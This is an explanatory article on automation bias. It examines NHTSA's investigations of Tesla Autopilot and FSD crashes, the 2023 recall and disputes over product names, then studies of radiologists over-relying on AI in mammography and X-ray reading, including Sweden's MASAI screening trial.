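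Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (no driver needed), and Tesla puts Autopilot at Level 2. At that level the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over whenever the system gets something wrong. According to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, Tesla says both products require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

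The system does nearly all the continuous work of driving, and the driver's main task is to notice the rare hazard it misses. The driver must therefore never assume that the road is safe because the system has given no warning.

### A white trailer against a bright sky

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a trailer crossing a highway in Florida, and the driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky.

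This was a miss of a kind that gives the driver no warning. When Autosteer can't find the lane markings, it can detect the problem and sound a chime. Here the software did not detect the trailer, so the car carried on as it would on an empty road. The driver could notice the danger only by seeing the trailer. In the checking formula from the first section, the chance of catching the error (d) was therefore high for a driver looking ahead and zero for one looking elsewhere.

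The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated the crash and did not identify a safety-related defect trend. Its closing report noted that Tesla had since introduced a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored visual alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The rule made sense as a response to a missed obstacle, because the software can't warn drivers about something it hasn't detected but can remind them to watch the road.

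### Why drivers stop watching

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system fails to react to a hazard once every 50,000 miles on average, and a driver uses it for 6,000 miles a year. The driver has about an 89% chance of going one year without a failure and about a 70% chance of going three. After three years, most drivers will therefore have seen no failures, just as most users of a good alarm never encounter a missed fault.

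Under the checking formula, a reasonable driver who underestimates how often the system fails, and how badly, can decide that watching the road isn't worth the effort. If the system fails once in 50,000 miles, a driver going 60 miles an hour has to watch for about 833 hours per failure. If an hour of watching takes 5 dollars' worth of effort and always catches the failure, catching one costs about 4,200 dollars, which is well worth it if the failure could kill someone. But a driver who believes the system fails once in 5 million miles will put the cost at about 420,000 dollars. If that driver also expects a dented bumper rather than a death, reading a message on the phone will seem harmless.

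Making the system fail less often does not necessarily reduce crashes, because drivers may catch a smaller share of the remaining failures. Suppose drivers catch 95% of failures when failures are common, but only 50% once the system fails a tenth as often. Over a distance in which the old system fails 100 times, drivers miss 5 failures. The new system fails 10 times over the same distance and drivers still miss 5, so the number of crashes stays the same.

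A driver may fully intend to watch the road and still stop paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) uses the researchers' term "automation complacency" for the loss of vigilance that comes when a car handles routine driving smoothly. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 31 metres in each second that the driver looks away.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

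In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents in which Teslas with Autosteer on were involved with stationary emergency vehicles, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). It grew into a review of 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary, sets aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The remaining 467 fall into three groups:

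| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently without meaning to | 111 |

NHTSA concluded that foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), reports 14 deaths in 13 of the frontal collisions. One of these 13 crashes, in Virginia in July 2023, closely resembled the 2016 crash. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path.

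For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A little physics shows what these times mean. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a driver needs it to be visible for at least

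t + v / (2a)

where t is the time the driver takes to start braking, v is the car's speed and a is how hard it brakes. At 70 miles an hour (31 metres per second) with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the second term is 2.2 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs to see the obstacle for 3.7 seconds, so five seconds is enough with more than a second to spare. A driver who takes four seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake needs 6.2 seconds and will hit it. Even when there is too little time to stop, braking helps. With three seconds of visibility and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 40 miles an hour instead of 70, with a third of the energy.

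Few of the drivers reacted early enough to make much difference. In 135 crashes where the data showed what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

These figures are good evidence that the drivers in these crashes weren't watching the road, but they don't show how common inattention is among Autopilot users, because there is no crash to investigate when a driver catches an error in time. The figures also lack a comparison group, which matters because people who drive without assistance sometimes fail to look at the road too. Researchers would need to observe similar drivers on similar roads with and without Autopilot to establish that it makes drivers less attentive.

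### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

Alerts that tell drivers to pay attention can miss a distracted driver. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's pre-recall requirements for engagement. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is looking at the road. If the car gives no alert while a driver reads a message, the driver may conclude that this much attention is enough.

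NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier, because it monitored drivers weakly while letting them use the system very freely. For example, in some crashes on wet roads, drivers had Autopilot on in conditions outside Tesla's own recommendations, and the system had not prevented it. A driver who switches on a feature and finds that it works could easily conclude that the conditions are suitable.

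When a driver using Autopilot tried to adjust the car's path by hand, the steering wheel resisted, and enough force switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Tesla's design made it a nuisance to help steer, which probably encouraged drivers to leave the steering to the car.

Autopilot also led to confusion about which features were on. When a driver turned the wheel, Autosteer could switch off while cruise control kept the car at speed, and the driver might not notice, just as the crew of the Royal Majesty did not notice a change of mode. NHTSA studied 55 crashes of this type in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

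### The recall of two million cars

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, which meant sending them new software over the air. In its recall report, Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, but it also wrote that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy:

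| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer is off | An optional setting turns Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, and overriding the steering then cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and other controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
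| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher on the centre screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

With the first change, the car slows down when Autosteer turns off, so even a driver who is looking at a phone will feel it. But the setting was off by default on cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and the drivers who most need it are probably the least likely to look for it. NHTSA's testers could also change the setting while driving.

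The larger text reaches every driver of the two models, but it helps only those who look at the screen, and they have to look away from the road to do so.

In April 2024, four and a half months after the recall, NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars with the new software, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of grip and five followed an accidental override. The agency's test centre compared cars with and without the new software while the cabin camera was obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings started.

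The test result is more informative than the crash count. The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash, but nobody could have expected it to. Before the recall, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year, or 18 a month. The later rate of 20 in four and a half months is much lower, but the 20 came from a preliminary count, and cars received the software at different times. A fair comparison needs the number of miles driven with each version of the software, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide week by week. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99%, had the remedy by January 2026.

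### Cameras that don't register how badly they see

FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded, for example because of glare or dust. The driver gets a warning if the software detects the problem, but otherwise the car keeps driving with a degraded view and nothing on the screen shows it.

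NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found similar crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects there were more, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling made such crashes hard to identify. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation that it estimates covers 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026).

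The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla submitted its report in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or in which cars.

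A driver in fog or low sun has one advantage over the officers of the Royal Majesty, because the driver can see that visibility is poor. But the driver doesn't know how much glare the cameras can tolerate. If FSD has handled low sun on a hundred evenings, the lack of a warning on the next one seems to mean that the cameras are working well enough.

A warning just before impact is almost worthless. By the stopping formula above, a driver at 70 miles an hour who needs three seconds to look up and brake must get the warning 5.2 seconds ahead, about 160 metres before the obstacle. Because the cameras can't trigger a warning about an obstacle they can't detect, the system has to warn as soon as their view degrades, whether or not anything is in the way. Most of these warnings would be unnecessary, and drivers might learn to ignore them, as laboratory participants did with false alarms. Slowing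 the car as well would give drivers more time, even if they ignored the warning.

### What a name promises

A system's name helps shape what drivers expect it to do before they first use it. NHTSA wrote that "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers mostly use words such as "assist" or "team". The name "Autopilot" is accurate for people who know that pilots have to supervise an aircraft's autopilot, but most car buyers don't know this.

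A system's name could affect a driver's trust for years, as a simple model of learning shows. In the model, the distance a driver expects between failures is their initial guess plus the miles they have driven without a failure. Suppose one driver initially expects a failure every 1,000 miles from a system called "lane assist", and another expects one every 100,000 miles from "Full Self-Driving". After 10,000 miles without a failure, they expect one every 11,000 and 110,000 miles respectively, still a tenfold difference. If the true figure is 50,000, the first driver is too cautious and the second too trusting, although both have had the same experience.

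In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot", and Tesla stopped using it in its California marketing.

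In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry objected that the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" could mislead drivers, because they remain fully responsible. Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is seeking approval in more countries (Moon, 2026, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*). But UA.News' *Tesla renames Full Self-Driving in Europe after German objections* reports that the new German web page largely repeats the American one with the name replaced. Tesla still promises there that the car can take its driver "almost anywhere" with minimal intervention.

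An American court case shows how hard it is to trace the effect of such promises. Tesla owners in California sued as a group over the company's claim that its cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, an appeals court ruled in October 2026 that they could not proceed as a group, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement. The court did not decide whether the claim was false.

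None of these rulings measured how drivers behave. A name can mislead buyers without making them look away from the road, and a driver who knows that the system needs supervision can still become inattentive after a year without a failure. NHTSA's argument about the name is plausible, but its evidence on monitoring and on the time drivers had to react is much stronger.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla says the driver operates the car and is responsible for its movement at all times. In its recall report, Tesla points out that Autosteer monitors the driver, refuses to switch on in unsuitable conditions and may warn the driver or restrict the car's speed when Autosteer's functions deteriorate. The California Highway Patrol also said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility, after a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield in October 2026 and seriously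 injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

The driver may well deserve the blame in such a case, but that doesn't settle what caused the crash. If a design predictably leads some people to stop watching, changing it can prevent crashes that blaming drivers won't. This is why NHTSA calls the misuse foreseeable. CNA reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos don't show how common this is, but they suggest that the monitoring sometimes fails to wake a sleeping driver.

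Tesla also claims on its German page that its system is seven times safer than human drivers. UA.News reports that, according to a note on the page, this figure is based on an estimated average for the United States. A comparison like this has several problems.

NHTSA found that Tesla's published crash rates typically count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that Tesla largely receives data only on those crashes. Airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. If Tesla's rates were compared with an average for human drivers that included every police-reported crash, a system exactly as safe as those drivers would look 5.6 times safer. Tesla also misses some severe crashes because the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna.

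The mix of roads also affects the comparison, particularly for Autopilot, whose steering feature Tesla designed for highways. Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, with or without assistance. If people do 90% of their assisted driving on highways but only 30% of their driving overall, there are 0.65 crashes per million miles of assisted driving and 1.55 per million miles overall. The system appears more than twice as safe, although it has no effect. Teslas also tend to be newer than the average car, and newer cars have better brakes and other safety equipment.

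Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the system together, including every time the driver stepped in. It could show that assisted driving is safer overall even though an attentive driver would have avoided most of the remaining crashes. NHTSA's findings on over-reliance also do not rule out that Autopilot saves lives on balance, because the agency examined crashes and did not estimate how many Autopilot had prevented.

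*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly US crashes in which federal records list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged. The public records are partly redacted, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn more from them.

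## Wrong AI suggestions in reading mammograms and chest X-rays

NHTSA had no comparison group of similar drivers without Autopilot, but research on AI in breast screening does have a comparison group. In laboratory tests, wrong AI suggestions mislead even experienced radiologists. A Swedish trial compared screening with and without AI in more than 100,000 women, and screening with AI found more cancers, with no sign that it missed more.

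### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The ratings followed BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. These are its five main categories:

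| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | An earlier follow-up |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Very probably cancer | Biopsy |

Ratings were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America:

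| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still gave the wrong rating on six or seven of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high. Their mean degree of bias on these was 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other two groups.

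These figures give only an upper limit on the over-reliance rate, about 80% for the inexperienced group, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong category. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the figures don't show how they would have done alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly without help, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

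Some of the errors would also matter much more than others. Rating a category 2 mammogram as 3 leads to an extra check-up, while rating a category 5 mammogram as 2 could lead to the woman's death. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, uses a more lenient score. It groups categories 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, and counts any answer in the right group as accurate.

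Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI system, which let them control its errors. But a real system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, and its errors may be easier or harder to spot than invented ones. The simulated system's first ten suggestions were also all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it just before it began to fail.

The error rate of 30% matters most for judging the practical harm. At that rate, the inexperienced group's overall accuracy would be

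0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8% ≈ 62%

which is worse than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. They accepted too many wrong suggestions and also turned down about a fifth of the right ones. With 5% wrong suggestions and the same behaviour, their accuracy would be about 77%. Radiologists might accept an even larger share of errors if errors were that rare, but this could lower the figure by only one more point.

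### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

A radiologist can disagree with a wrong suggestion, but when software misses a cancer, there may be nothing on the screen to question. Researchers studied this problem long before current AI, in computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

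Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe three ways in which a missing mark can make a radiologist miss a cancer:

- The radiologist searches the image less thoroughly and never sees the cancer.
- The radiologist sees it and suspects cancer, but takes the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless. CAD's designers did not intend this, and the procedure forbade radiologists to withdraw a recall because a mark was missing.
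- The radiologist sees it but wants stronger evidence than they would have needed without the software.

In Alberdi and colleagues' study, CAD prevented some errors and caused others, depending on the radiologist and the case. Earlier studies had looked at averages and concluded that CAD helped or made no difference. CAD also caused errors when radiologists distrusted it, so Alberdi and colleagues reject complacency as the explanation.

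Another proposed cause, which doesn't involve relying on the software, is that radiologists spend time working out why CAD has marked a harmless spot and so have less time to search the rest of the image. Reducing the false marks would help with this, but telling radiologists to trust CAD less would not.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested current AI with ten readers (people qualified to interpret mammograms) from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software, which marked regions it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

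The researchers filled the set with real errors by the software. It included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had given a false alarm, along with 26 cancers and 6 healthy women that it had classified correctly. The median results for the AI's errors were:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: share the reader caught | 71% | 39% |
| False alarms by the AI: share the reader correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |

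Without AI, the typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers that the software missed. Six weeks later, the same readers used AI and typically found only five or six of them. This is strong evidence that they took the lack of a flag from the software as a sign that there was no cancer.

The second row is more surprising because readers recalled fewer healthy women with the AI, even though its false alarms should have led them to recall more. Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The AI could have caused this, as in the third mechanism that Alberdi and colleagues describe. But every reader did the round without AI first, so the experiment can't rule out that readers became less cautious the second time regardless of the AI.

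The eye-tracking results are consistent with this explanation. On images with cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had caught without AI, although an average over the whole image could hide a larger change at the cancer itself. Readers probably looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them.

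Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers acknowledged further limitations. They tested software from only one company, and the readers had little experience of using AI.

Experience seems to protect radiologists from false alarms better than from misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI falsely reported one, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. In Taib and colleagues' study, experienced readers also resisted false alarms, yet they missed many of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. An experienced reader can recognise a harmless spot when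 the software marks it, but has to find an unmarked cancer without that help.

### Scores, heatmaps and stored results

The software in Taib and colleagues' experiment showed a score with each mark, which may be another reason readers dismissed its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored 35% and one 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. Readers may have found these scores reassuring.

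If 35% were a well-calibrated probability of cancer, it would have been a good reason for recall. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an early analysis of the Swedish trial, in which only about 28% of the women recalled with AI support had cancer. The readers were right to dismiss these marks, but they could also dismiss a real cancer because its score looked low. Software that shows a percentage should make clear what the percentage means.

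With a threshold of 10, readers also can't tell a region that scored 9 from one that scored 0. Taib and colleagues suggest that companies set their thresholds to avoid misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But AuntMinnie reports that readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none, so a lower threshold would slow them down. Over time, more false marks might also lead readers to ignore true ones, as false alarms did in the laboratory alarm experiments.

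A heatmap is another way to display an AI's findings. It colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a finding, which can help a radiologist check it. If the AI reports a lung tumour but the heatmap highlights a collarbone, the radiologist has reason to doubt the finding.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found that explanations helped radiologists search 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on diseased and healthy X-rays, was 83.8% for radiologists who saw explanations and 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's verdict. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is their accuracy on the diseased X-rays, all of the gain came from healthy ones, where accuracy rose from about 68% to 77%.

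This makes sense because a heatmap shows where to look when checking a false alarm. It is much less useful when the AI misses a lesion, because it may leave the lesion uncoloured and draw attention to other areas. In the checking formula, a heatmap lowers c, the effort of checking an alarm, but may also lower d, the chance of catching a miss.

Other results are less favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

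Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 healthcare studies that dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of them, explanations such as heatmaps or confidence scores helped clinicians understand the AI or diagnose more accurately. But 22 showed that the format mattered, with some formats increasing mental effort or leading users to over-rely on the AI because it seemed more certain than it was. (Some studies reported both.)

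*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps and yes/no verdicts from an AI that performed badly. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones judged X-rays of arms and hands. For each image, they gave an answer, saw a heatmap and could change their answer. They then saw the AI's verdict on the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their answer again.

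The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, or 57%. Nine of the 21 showed an abnormality such as a fracture, so answering "nothing wrong" every time would have been just as accurate. The AI's feedback still improved participants' accuracy overall, but not for students judging abnormal X-rays. Participants presumably noticed some of the AI's errors, since they reported trusting it less by the end even though the researchers never told them the right answers. But its feedback didn't improve their accuracy when it was wrong.

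The way an AI system's results are presented can include what users are told will happen to them afterwards. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, the first time without AI. In the other three sessions, the radiologists saw invented AI results, 12 of them wrong. Before one of these sessions, the researchers told them that nobody would save the AI results. Wrong AI results increased the radiologists' false-positive rate, according to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*.

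A saved AI result could affect a radiologist's decision by making it riskier to disagree with the AI. If the AI flags a scan, the radiologist clears it and the patient turns out to have cancer, the saved result could become evidence in a lawsuit. Recalling the patient is therefore safer for the radiologist, even if the flag looks wrong. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. That may help if radiologists feel accountable for checking the image, but feeling accountable for contradicting the AI could make over-reliance worse.

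AI output can also make radiologists more confident without changing their ratings, an effect that a measure counting only changed answers would miss. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees gave several reasons for changing a rating after seeing the AI's output, including that the output had shown them something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

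### Errors that follow a pattern

The wrong results in these experiments were mostly scattered across the test set. A real system can also make systematic errors, for example on images from one model of scanner. Its overall accuracy can be high even if it is wrong about most patients in a small group.

AI tends to miss the same cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined this using images from Norway's breast screening programme. The software scores each examination from 1 to 10. An older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which were discovered between screening rounds after radiologists had found nothing. Some interval cancers are too small to see at screening or have not yet developed, but others are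 visible on the screening images in hindsight.

The software is therefore least likely to help where radiologists most need it, and a radiologist is less likely to catch the cancers it misses than you would expect from its overall record. A newer version improved on the cancers that radiologists had found, giving 93.5% of them the top score, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%).

A system can also become biased when the conditions in which it is used change. Rainey and colleagues' AI was trained on a public collection of about 40,000 images. It performed well on test images from the same collection but poorly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' experiment, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that software updates to the AI or the mammography machine may change the AI's performance without even experienced radiologists noticing.

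Radiologists might not notice when an update makes the software worse. For example, suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, of which 40 show cancer, and an update lowers the share of cancers that the software marks from 90% to 80%. The software now leaves eight cancers a year unmarked instead of four. No individual reading can reveal the change, because the four extra misses are spread over 5,000 readings. If the radiologist also misses those cancers, they may not come to light for a year or two.

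Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. This seems a better safeguard than asking radiologists to be more vigilant, since they can't see a pattern of errors from single cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives an example from outside imaging. Hospitals were using a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and routine use had not revealed its weakness. Independent testing gave it a score of 0.63 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

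### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence on AI in actual screening comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

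The AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Only one radiologist read about 90% of the examinations in the AI group, so relying too much on a low score could have done serious harm.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
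| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to Sánchez.

Interval cancers are the best test of over-reliance on the AI when it flags nothing, because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Under the trial's preset criterion, AI support could increase the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This makes a large increase unlikely, but the data are still compatible with an increase of up to 18% and do not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

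The rise in sensitivity also needs some care. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. The rest of the extra cancers may have been ones that the next screening would have caught, or ones that would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early may be valuable, but finding the second kind leads to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

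Other screening programmes report similar gains in detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women that found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

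*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI with two other prospective studies and got a detection ratio of 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55. It advises against using this figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. In Korea, for example, radiologists who worked alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. That comparison is better evidence of how AI helps a single reader than MASAI is, because MASAI also changed how many radiologists read each image.

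### Why over-reliance need not make screening worse

Laboratory experiments and screening trials can reach different results and both be right. Experiments with many AI errors measure how people respond when an error occurs, while trials measure the total effect of many correct outputs and a few errors.

Taib and colleagues found that readers caught 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. Suppose the same thing happens in screening, and let s be the share of cancers that the AI marks. Readers with AI will still find more cancers overall if

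s × G > (1 − s) × 32

where G is the gain, in percentage points, in the share of marked cancers that they catch. In Taib and colleagues' set the AI had marked 26 of the 40 cancers, or 65%, so G would have to exceed 17 points. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, a gain of 4 points is enough. The same degree of over-reliance can therefore make readers worse with one system and better with another.

The share of cancers among cases the AI did not flag differs just as much. Of the 20 cases that the AI had classified as negative in Taib and colleagues' experiment, 14 were cancers. We can roughly estimate the share for MASAI from the Norwegian figures, because the trial used the same older version of the software. If the software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers, about 1.7 cancers per 1,000 women had a lower score. About 900 of every 1,000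 women had a lower score, so fewer than 1 in 500 of them had cancer.

A radiologist who spends less time on mammograms with low AI scores and more on those with high scores may find more cancers in a working day. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This habit can lead to errors when the AI marks the wrong area or nothing at all. In an RSNA press release, Gommers acknowledged that relying on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but argued that the risk is relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists.

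False alarms also do less damage in screening than Dratsch and colleagues' results might suggest. Their participants saw suggestions that were mostly right, whereas only about 6 in 100 women with the top score in MASAI had cancer, by the same rough estimate. The radiologists in MASAI therefore had good reason to look for themselves before recalling anyone. Further tests also usually correct a wrong recall, though only after the woman has been through worry and inconvenience.

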